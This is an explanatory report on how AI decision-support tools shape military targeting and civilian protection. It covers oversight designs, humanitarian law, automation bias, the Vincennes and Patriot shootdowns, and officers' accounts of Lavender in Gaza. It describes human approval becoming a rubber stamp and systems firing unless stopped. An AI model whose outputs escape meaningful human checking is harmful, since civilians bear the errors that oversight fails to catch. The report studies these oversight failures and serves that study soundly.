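# Human-in-the-Loop and Decision-Aid Designs for AI That Supports Decisions About Protecting Civilians

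## How AI supports decisions about civilians, and where the human stands

Armed forces, peacekeepers and aid organisations regularly make decisions that civilians' lives depend on. An army's targeting staff choose a building to attack and check that it is a lawful military target, which lawyers call target verification. They estimate how many civilians the attack will kill or injure. They also maintain a no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals, and have to notice when a clinic moves. Officials decide whether to warn a town that fighting is coming, and relief agencies decide which district gets the next food convoy.

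Software can now play a part in all of these decisions. An AI decision-support system uses AI to analyse data and offer information or recommendations to a person, who then decides. That person may study a map for an hour and form their own view, or may have twenty seconds to accept or reject a conclusion the software has already produced. An army could truthfully say that a human made the decision in both cases.

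### What the software does

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support tools back to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always produces the same answer from the same figures. Newer systems instead learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data. They can recognise a tank in drone video or pick out useful passages in intercepted calls, and some also draft the briefing. An officer who doubts the range formula's answer can redo the sum on paper, but nobody can do that with the calculation a trained network uses to identify a "probable weapons store".

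The output varies too. Some systems only describe, which means that they collect data and lay it out for someone to read. Others predict. The US National Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly did this with phone records from Pakistan, giving people scores according to how far their calls and travel fitted the pattern of a courier for a terrorist group. A system that prescribes goes further and recommends a course of action, such as which target to hit and with what weapon. Plenty of systems do more than one of these things. (Nadibaidze and colleagues, whose sorting this is, are wary of the word "support" itself, since it takes for granted that the software helps. They keep it because everyone else in the debate uses it.)

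An autonomous weapon system, unlike a decision-support system, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that it need not contain AI, and that people sometimes count landmines as an example. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used only in the mission phase, while decision-support systems can be used in any phase. Blanchard and Bruun think the use of decision-support systems in setting overall goals is still mostly aspirational.

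Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems also differ in how their errors cause harm. If an autonomous weapon wrongly identifies a civilian as a fighter (a false positive), it attacks unless something stops it. The same error in a decision-support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Designers of autonomous weapons therefore rely on limits set in advance (the kinds of target, the area, the length of the operation) and on a means of stopping the weapon. With decision support, preventing harm depends heavily on whether the user can challenge or disregard a wrong output.

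The same hardware can be a decision aid or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. In the manual mode of the American Patriot air-defence system, the system detects and selects a target, but the operator has to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target without the operator. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system must therefore be classified by its use, including the settings, the orders and the rules for opening fire.

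### Three designs and the test that separates them

Two questions sort these arrangements. Who forms the judgement? And what happens if the person does nothing?

In a **decision aid**, the system supplies information or analysis and a person makes the decision. In a **human-in-the-loop design**, the system proposes a decision, which takes effect only if a person approves it. In both designs, nothing follows if the person does nothing. In a **human-on-the-loop design**, the system acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it. An autonomous weapon with a supervisor who can override it is an example. If nobody is watching the weapon, there is no human in or on the loop.

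Requiring human approval is cautious for attacks but can be reckless for evacuation warnings. If the officer who must approve an attack is absent or distracted, the attack does not go ahead and nobody in the target area is harmed by it. But if sirens sound only after a duty officer approves them, and that officer is asleep, the town gets no warning. A siren that sounds unless someone cancels it would protect people better, although it would cause some false alarms, and people will stop responding if there are too many.

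Writers use terms such as "human in the loop" differently. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, holds that decision-support systems have a human in the loop "by definition", because a human operator makes the ultimate decision, and many lawyers use the term this way. Nadibaidze and colleagues describe humans as remaining "in" or "on" the loop, and add that neither position guarantees any particular quality of involvement. The lawyers' broad usage helps distinguish decision support from autonomous weapons. But it gives the same label to an officer who consults a map and an officer who presses a button, and anyone assessing whether oversight protects civilians has to be able to tell those two roles apart.

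### One strike decision, function by function

Engineering psychologists studied how to divide work between people and machines well before the current wave of AI. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which offered designers a way to decide which functions to automate and how far. They split a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has four levels of automation rather than one overall level. They took such care because automation changes what people do, as well as replacing some of it.

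The degrees are based on a ladder of ten steps that Sheridan and William Verplank devised in the 1970s. On one step, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves, which is the human-in-the-loop design. On the next, human-on-the-loop, the computer carries out its suggestion unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Critics object that the ladder only describes cases in which more automation means less human control, and Sheridan said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken it. The split into four functions is of more practical use here.

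In a hypothetical case, an army suspects that an armed group keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town, two streets from a clinic. The table shows the same decision under each design.

| Function | Decision aid | Human in the loop | Human on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Software assembles drone video, phone signals and the no-strike list | Same | Same |
| Analysing it | Software marks vehicles and people; an analyst works out what they mean | Software labels the warehouse a rocket store, with a score of 87 out of 100 | Same |
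| Choosing | An officer decides whether to attack, when and with what | Software proposes an attack, a time and a weapon; an officer approves or rejects | Software selects the attack, the time and the weapon |
| Acting | A crew fires on the officer's order | The weapon launches after approval | The weapon launches after 30 seconds unless the officer stops it |
| If the officer does nothing | No attack | No attack | The missile hits the warehouse |

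In practice, a decision aid can start to work more like the middle column describes even if nobody changes the procedure. A ranked list is enough to cause this.

Suppose software scores 200 buildings in a town for how likely each is to hold rockets and ranks them, but never proposes an attack. The staff have time to study only the top ten before the evening meeting, so no one reviews the other 190. Each of the ten comes with its score and the images and phone records used to produce it. If a family moved into one of these buildings last week and the score doesn't account for families, the file won't show that they are there. The officer reads the file, asks a question or two, and approves an attack. This is formally the officer's decision, but the software's ranking had already determined most of it.

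Blanchard and Bruun note that a system that prioritises targets influences which potential targets the user sees and concentrates on. Wood and colleagues add that the way a choice is presented can change what people choose, an effect called framing, and warn that this can undermine careful judgement. In the four-function scheme, the designer automated only the analysis, but in effect this automated the choice as well. The problem is also hard to detect from outside, because nobody can tell from the approvals alone whether a staff that approves all ten buildings every evening has an excellent list or has stopped judging.

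The same thing happens with lists meant to help people. If an aid agency uses software to rank villages by need and has lorries for only ten of them, the eleventh village gets no delivery, and perhaps no one at the agency ever looked at that village's figures.

The work attributed to "the officer" is also usually divided among many people. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate by the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof that intelligence personnel perform about 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. Several systems may also be linked, so that one program's output becomes evidence for the next. The person who gives final approval may know little about what the earlier people and systems contributed.

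### The rules that the decision has to satisfy

International humanitarian law, the body of law that governs armed conflict, sets the standard for decisions about civilians, including those that AI supports. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* sets out the rules that bind warring parties by custom. Three of these rules matter most in decisions about attacks.

Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters, and civilian objects from military ones, and to attack only fighters and military objects. Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. An object counts as military if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or capturing it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can thus become a target when troops fire from its windows,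 and stop being one when they leave. Software that relies on data collected months earlier may therefore misclassify buildings.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that this limit applies even when the target is lawful. There is no fixed ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. A program can estimate that an attack will kill four civilians, but a person has to judge whether four deaths are excessive given the attack's purpose.

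As precautions, attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Under the rules Henckaerts lists, the parties to the conflict must also let impartial relief reach civilians in need, subject to the parties' right of control.

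Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Such doubt is common because many fighters wear no uniform. Article 44, in the ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, covers conflicts in which an armed fighter cannot distinguish himself from the civilian population. He keeps his combatant status if he carries his arms openly during an engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for an attack.

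From 2015, the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual rejected any legal duty to presume civilian status. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the department also considered the presumption unwise in operations, arguing in part that defenders might feel freer to mix fighters with civilians. The department reversed its position on 31 July 2023. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, reports that the revised text establishes the presumption and adds material on feasible precautions to verify a target, but finds that the changes create confusion about how to apply them.

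The presumption of civilian status matters for software that gives people scores. Whoever sets the score above which a person counts as a fighter makes a single decision about how much doubt is tolerable for everyone in the database. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 adults, 1,000 are fighters. If the software flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians, it produces 900 correct flags and 990 false ones. More than half of the people flagged are civilians, despite the low error rate, because there are 99 civilians for every fighter.

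An officer who reviews names at the end of such a process relies on several earlier decisions, which Wolf describes. First, someone decides which group of people the law allows the army to attack. Someone then chooses whether soldiers on the spot, analysts with files, or software will sort individuals into or out of that group, and which features count as signs of membership. After the sorting, the army has to find each person selected and confirm their identity. An error at any of these steps can kill civilians. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because of an error at the last step. The attackers mistook the embassy for a different building; nobody had judged an embassy to be a lawful target.

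Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at each of these stages, because careless work at one can undo careful work at another. This seems right, since a reviewer who carefully checks that each person shows the features will still approve the wrong people if the features are bad. Wolf develops the argument using published accounts of Lavender, a system that Israel reportedly used to identify members of armed groups in Gaza, but leaves open whether those accounts are accurate.

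The duty extends only to what is "feasible", a word that negotiators of the 1977 treaty discussed at length. It is usually read as "practicable or practically possible", taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. An army may therefore consider the military drawbacks of a precaution. For example, the same staff will review fewer names if they spend longer on each, and more real fighters will escape notice if the software has to meet a stricter standard before it flags anyone. Wolf weighs these drawbacks against the number of civilians the precaution would save. The customary rules do not mention software or specify how many people must look at a target or for how long, although some governments require human oversight as a matter of policy.

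### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Every design that keeps a person involved assumes that the person will catch at least some of the software's mistakes. People fail to do this in two well-known ways.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, by following its wrong advice or by missing what it does not flag. It takes a different form in each design. With a decision aid, an analyst may not search the part of the map where the software has marked nothing. With a human in the loop, the officer may approve the warehouse because the score is 87. With a human on the loop, the supervisor may watch the countdown and let it run. Nadibaidze and colleagues call people whose approval has become a formality "rubber stamps", and think the danger is greatest when events move fast.

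Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. An officer who overrules a correct warning that a building is a school, because of an informant or a hunch, puts children in danger by using the independent judgement that oversight is supposed to provide. People worry about this tendency less in discussions of targeting, perhaps because they picture the machine proposing an attack and the human holding back.

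Before AI entered the targeting debate, the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley had called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of useful automation "disuse". They listed workload and the machine's reliability and consistency among the things that affect how well people monitor it, and warned that individuals differ so much that it is hard to predict who will rely on a machine and when. A commander can try to correct overreliance by ordering staff to be more sceptical of the software, and they may well reject more of its false positives. But unless they can tell its good advice from its bad, they will also reject more of its correct warnings about clinics and schools.

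## Two air-defence failures: the Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

Air-defence crews worked with highly automated weapons long before today's AI, and two of their worst failures are documented in detail. In 1988 the computers on the warship Vincennes held correct data about an airliner, but the crew came to believe otherwise and shot it down. In 2003 the American Patriot system's software classified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and nobody overruled it in time.

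### A climbing airliner that the crew thought was diving

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled trip to Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later two missiles from the Vincennes hit it and killed all 290 people on board.

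The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and sent radio queries to their transponders, which reply with a code. It recorded this data on tape, along with many of the buttons its operators pressed. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the tapes with the crew's recollections. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off. It was above 12,000 feet when the captain turned the firing key and at 13,500 feet when the missiles reached it. It flew at about 380 knots inside a recognised air route, and its transponder replied only in the mode that civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can use that mode too, so the reply did not prove that the aircraft was harmless. But the crew told Captain Will Rogers that an F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship and gaining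 speed.

The F-14 label came from a mistake with the device that queries aircraft transponders. The identification supervisor set the device to a particular distance from the ship, and the setting did not follow an aircraft as it moved. He left it set to the distance of Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The investigators think that a military aircraft on the ground there may have replied with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, and that unusual atmospheric conditions carried the signal to the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14. The petty officer who coordinated tactical information then queried the airliner again and got only the civilian-mode reply, but stayed convinced it was a fighter.

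The Vincennes crew had reason to expect an attack, because intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. Regional orders also told ships to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which is nearly the opposite of presuming that an aircraft is civilian. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that mistaking the aircraft for an F-14 made little difference, because the captain would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft with that label the same way.

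The altitude error is harder to explain. Four large screens in front of the captain and his advisers showed each aircraft's position and course but could not show its current altitude, which appeared only as a number on small readouts at individual consoles. When the airliner was less than 15 nautical miles away, the same petty officer began to call out that it was descending. The investigators suggested that he called out distances which others heard as altitudes, or that he confused the two numbers on his readout. They also drew on Navy medical experts, who proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the data to fit. The captain's air-warfare adviser did not check the readout in front of him, which would have shown that the airliner was climbing. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the men reporting to him.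 Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through about half a minute after the missiles hit it.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, puts more of the blame on the designers. In the 1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served in combat on ships with earlier versions of the technology, argued that the Aegis display should show whether an aircraft was rising or falling. He lost the argument, so operators in battle had to compare altitude readings from different moments, in their heads or on a scratch pad.

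Ding also discusses a theory that the crew got the wrong aircraft's altitude because a track number had been reassigned. The Vincennes first filed the airliner as 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another ship was using for it. 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier, so anyone who asked about 4474 would have heard about a descending plane. The US Department of Defense investigators ruled out a different fault, in which two aircraft share the number 4131. Their timeline records an operator calling up 4474 for five seconds, about two minutes before the launch. The aircraft with that number was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 and 450 knots that two crew members later remembered. This evidence is suggestive, but it does not show that anyone read out the wrong aircraft's altitude.

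Another American ship, USS Sides, was outside the gunfight and tracking the same airliner from about 18 miles away. Her captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat to his ship, and one of his crew thought it was a flight of pilgrims to Mecca. On the Vincennes, too, an officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers, the ship's captain, raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers had known about the contact for less than four minutes and had about one minute to make his final decision. Meanwhile, a gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to bring another to bear that books and equipment were falling off the desks.

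The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one piece of information would have settled the matter. The investigators concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the data in his combat system, he might not have fired. Their conclusion supports the lesson that people can misread correct data under stress, but it is a weak argument for letting Aegis decide, because Aegis could not recognise aircraft types and an attacker can also climb and use a civilian code.

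### Patriot and the missiles that were not there

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and probably stopped every one. The other two of their 11 engagements each shot down a friendly aircraft, killing three airmen in total.

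In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that an engineer at the contractor told him they had adapted this mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot had to work in the much more crowded air below, and early studies found its software too "brittle" to do so because it handled unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. In its first guidance, the army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

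In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control every step. The army was very pleased with the results, and it then reduced both the experience and the training of its crews. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper, but the warning had no effect.

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. By the UK Ministry of Defence's account, they queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for a missile, and they launched. The British board of inquiry found those criteria much too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles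 available anywhere in the world rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have.

FlightGlobal (2004) reports that a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's transponder, while the crew thought it was working. The battery was in "autonomous mode", which here means without its usual links to other units. Part of its communications equipment was still on its way to the Gulf. FlightGlobal also describes the operators as newly trained. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery misidentified the Tornado while following its rules of engagement for self-defence.

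After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. About a week later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at a battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but because the battery was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for a ballistic missile, the interceptor found and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit. An army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who could have aborted the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

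Before the standby order, the system would launch if nobody intervened. The order stopped that, and the director reversed the change without realising it. The three shootdowns compare as follows on the four-function scheme.

| Function | Vincennes | Patriot and the Tornado | Patriot and the F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Largely automated | Largely automated | Largely automated |
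| Analysing it | Aegis tracked the aircraft; the crew decided what it was | Software classified the aircraft as a missile | Software reported a missile that did not exist |
| Choosing | The captain | The crew, following self-defence rules | Software, once the launchers were ready |
| Acting | The crew launched on the captain's authority | The crew launched | The system launched |
| If nobody did anything more | No launch | No launch, on the British account | Launch |

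The crew still had to decide whether to fire after the Tornado was misclassified, but this did not prevent the launch because they accepted the classification, as the army had taught them to. The Defense Science Board found that operators had learned to trust the software under a largely automatic procedure. That procedure would have suited a heavy missile attack, but the operators faced nine missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

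### Vigilance and lost skill

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people cannot stay highly vigilant for long when nothing unusual happens. When something does happen, an operator who has been watching a system is slower to notice and take over than one who has been controlling it. A long run without errors makes this worse because checking starts to seem pointless.

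Operators who supervise also lose skills they no longer practise, as do airline pilots who rely too heavily on automated controls. Simulators are of limited help, because the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in are also the hardest to train for. The army's own inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills". Hawley argues that such drills leave operators as brittle as the software, and that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automated in practice.

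The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Ding doubts that this would have helped much, since even an experienced crew would have had very little time or information to override the system. The Tornado case seems to support this view. Nothing on the display contradicted the missile symbol, and the silent transponder appeared to confirm it. Extra authority alone would not have given the crew a reason to hesitate, but narrower criteria or a working link to headquarters might have. More operator control also carries a risk, because operators who insist on checking each target could be overwhelmed if many ballistic missiles arrive at once.

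### What changed, and whether it worked

The Vincennes investigators recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the query device follow the selected aircraft. They also wanted crews to train among simulated airliners. Crist said he would have the "assumed enemy" rule corrected. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, and nobody faced discipline. These measures address faults that the investigation found, but their announcement is not evidence that later crews read altitude correctly under fire.

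The Air Force responded to the second Patriot shootdown by barring the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The batteries launched nothing more in that war, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the restriction was never tested against an attack. The army later added further checks on decisions to fire and taught operators to question the software's classifications, but did not lengthen their training much. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of later Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the test script.

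Ding blames the way the US military buys software. Contractors settle the design early, and soldiers try it when changes have become slow and expensive. Known faults can therefore remain for years. The Defense Science Board noted that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed badly in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly.

### Which features carry over to AI

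Neither Aegis nor Patriot learned from data. Patriot classified the Tornado using written criteria, which a board of inquiry could read and judge too broad. Investigators examining an error by a trained network may have no such criteria to read.

The time pressure is different too. The Patriot crew had a minute because they believed a missile was about to hit them. Staff who plan an attack on a building usually work to a deadline that their commanders set, and can often postpone the attack without risking their own lives. If software gives them more targets than they can study, they may also be overloaded rather than bored.

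The position of the person who approves does carry over. An officer who sees little more than a label and a score has no more grounds for refusal than the Patriot crew that saw a missile symbol. Colleagues may not provide an independent check either if they are all repeating one early mistake, as happened on the Vincennes.

The Vincennes investigation also depended on good records. As the Los Angeles Times reported in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its normal air corridor. Investigators could correct this because Aegis had recorded the flight. To correct a similar error after an AI-supported strike, they would need records of what the software showed, to whom, and when.

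## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. Israel responded with an exceptionally heavy bombing campaign in Gaza. Several intelligence officers who helped choose the targets later told journalists how they had used AI to do so. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its sister publication, Local Call, published their accounts. The officers are anonymous, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the reporting. The Israeli military denies the central claims.

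The officers describe three programs. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. "Where's Daddy?" alerts an officer when a marked person appears to have come home.

### From data to strike, according to the officers

The Gospel recommends sites to bomb by combining more data than the army's analysts could read. According to +972 Magazine's "A mass assassination factory" (November 2023), the sites include the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times produced only 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its AI-based targeting unit produced 100 a day in the 2021 fighting. An officer from that unit said he and his colleagues felt judged by how many targets they generated.

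In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) describes the second program, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers. The army held surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It trained Lavender on records of known members of the two groups' military wings to learn which characteristics they shared. Lavender then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics such a machine could use, including being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often.

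According to B., a senior officer who used Lavender, the score needed to mark someone changed during the war. He said officers lowered it on days when they ran out of targets and their superiors were shouting for more. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

At first, Lavender was only an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without asking why the software had marked someone or reading the underlying intelligence. B. reviewed dozens of people a day, spending about 20 seconds on each to make sure that the target was a man. The military wings have no women, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake.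 B. said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Officers then entered the names into tracking programs such as "Where's Daddy?" When the software showed that a man was at home, an officer marked the house for bombing, subject to a check on expected civilian deaths. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

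Hours could pass between the alert and the bombing. One of +972 Magazine's sources described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. but had moved elsewhere with his family before the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m. Two other families with children were in the building.

People approved the names and ordered the strikes, so none of this amounts to an autonomous weapon. By the officers' account, it was a human-in-the-loop design in which approving each name had been reduced to answering a single question.

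### The military's account

In a statement last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces call it "completely false" that the Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously or that the army uses them to strike in breach of international law (IDF, 2024). They say both systems are aids for intelligence analysts, and only an analyst can identify a target. The statement does not discuss "Where's Daddy?".

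The Gospel suggests buildings for an analyst to look at more closely. The analyst then examines the basis for the suggestion, consults other sources where relevant, and decides whether the building is a lawful target. An authorised intelligence officer must approve that decision. The military says Lavender is a general-purpose database that links existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and that staff update it regularly and verify its data. It also says that Lavender is not a list of people the army may attack, and that staff may not treat someone as a target solely because his name is in it.

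Identifying a target is also separate from attacking it. An operational commander decides whether to strike after considering operational, policy, humanitarian and legal matters. The procedures require feasible precautions and an individual assessment of each strike's expected military advantage and civilian harm. They do not permit strikes on whole categories of target without these individual assessments. The military adds that its analysts must work through vast amounts of data because Hamas has tens of thousands of militants and hides among civilians. It says the tools make their analysis more precise and less prone to error.

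In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Elliott (2024) thinks the two accounts can largely be reconciled, because the military describes the software's purpose and how the procedure is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. This explanation fits the software itself well. A database that displays everyone who fits a pattern can also serve as a machine that recommends 37,000 targets if little checking follows.

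Abraham's sources say the army gave them permission to skip the independent examination, while the military says its directives require one. The IDF describes the regulations "in force" but does not say what officers were told in October 2023. Its public statements also differ. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that the Gospel "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", as +972 Magazine reported. In its later statement, the IDF denies that the tools generate targets on their own.

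### How many mistakes get through

Suppose software proposes N targets, a share e of the proposals are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of those errors. The number of wrong approvals is then:

N × e × (1 − c)

By the officers' figures, the software marked 37,000 people (N) with an error rate of 10 percent (e), so it marked 3,700 people wrongly. If reviewers catch none of the errors (c = 0), they approve all 3,700. At 20 seconds per person, reviewing the whole list takes about 206 hours, which 26 people could complete in one eight-hour shift.

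The value of c depends on whether reviewers check anything that distinguishes the wrong names from the right ones. Checking that the target is male catches an error only when the person is a woman. Abraham's sources describe wrongly identified people who include police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, residents with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant once owned. B. said most of the errors arose when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man, and the check misses these errors because the new user is also male.

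If one in ten of the wrongly marked people were women, and reviewers recognised every one, they would catch a tenth of the errors (c = 0.1) and 3,330 wrong approvals would remain. Listening for longer would not help, because the check only establishes whether the voice is a man's.

Catching more errors requires different evidence, which takes longer to examine. In the table, only the 20 seconds, the 37,000 names and the 10 per cent error rate come from the officers. The other times and all the catch rates are assumptions.

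| Check | Time per person | Errors caught | Wrong approvals | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex only; all the errors are men | 20 seconds | 0% | 3,700 | 206 hours |
| Sex only; one error in ten is a woman | 20 seconds | 10% | 3,330 | 206 hours |
| Who uses the phone now | 5 minutes | 50% | 1,850 | 3,083 hours |
| Full review of the intelligence | 30 minutes | 80% | 740 | 18,500 hours |

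A hundred analysts working ten-hour days would need about three days for the phone check and nearly three weeks for the full review. They would also reject some real militants as targets. The delays and missed militants would hinder the army considerably, though mostly in pursuing people it considered unimportant.

The figure of 3,700 is the number of people wrongly marked. The number killed by mistake could be much lower, because the army did not bomb everyone on the list, or much higher, because a strike on a wrongly marked man at home could also kill his family. The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. One of them, E., told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Others say that the wholesale use of Lavender began only about two weeks into the war.

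The 10 per cent error rate is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 people, chance alone could put the true rate between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people wrongly marked. The moving threshold matters more, because lowering it adds people against whom the evidence is weaker. Suppose a strict threshold marks 20,000 people, of whom 4 per cent, or 800, are wrongly marked. Lowering it adds another 17,000 and brings the overall error rate to 10 per cent. The added group then contains 2,900 errors, or about one in six, and an officer who knows only the overall rate will trust those names too much.

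The war may also have made the scores less reliable. By late November 2023 it had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, according to UN figures that +972 Magazine cites. If Lavender did count changes of address and phone as suspicious, civilians who fled would have looked more like militants to the system than they had when the army trained it.

In the sample, staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. A police officer could therefore count as a correct result and still legally be a civilian. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians, because it was trained on data from people who communicate as civilians do.

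### Precautions at three stages

A reviewer can only deal with errors in the cases sent for review. Wolf holds that the duty to verify also covers the other steps, and considers what an army could do at each of three stages.

Wolf proposes nothing beyond the ordinary duty of care for **legal qualification**, the decision about which groups the army may attack, because armies do not appear to use AI for it. Abraham's sources say that after 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing, regardless of rank, as a target to be killed at home if necessary. In earlier wars it had treated only senior commanders this way. Because it now had to find tens of thousands of junior members, it came to rely on software.

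**Classification** means sorting individuals into or out of the group, and most of Wolf's precautions belong here. An army can choose a slower method if it produces fewer false positives, although Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why an AI method must produce more. It can also choose better features. Carrying ammunition for an armed group is itself what makes a man a lawful target. Membership of a WhatsApp group doesn't make anyone a target, and is useful only as a proxy, to the extent that it correlates with membership of the armed group. Proxies that are weak separately can be strong in combination, but an army has to find out how strong a given combination is.

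Wolf's first precaution is therefore to measure how many false positives a given set of features produces. The Israeli army did this, if the officers are right about the sample. In Wolf's view, if the rate is extremely high and reviewers do not correct the errors, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack. If the rate is lower, the army has to ask whether it could feasibly improve the features. Halving the errors saves many more civilians when two names in ten are wrong than when one in a hundred is.

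Setting the threshold involves a similar trade-off. In one of Wolf's examples, software that requires a person to show every feature is right 99 times in 100 but misses half of the real fighters. If it accepts people who show 90 per cent of the features, it finds more fighters but also marks more civilians. Wolf wants commanders to quantify both effects before choosing a threshold. Lowering it because the day's targets have run out, as B. described, ignores the risk to civilians.

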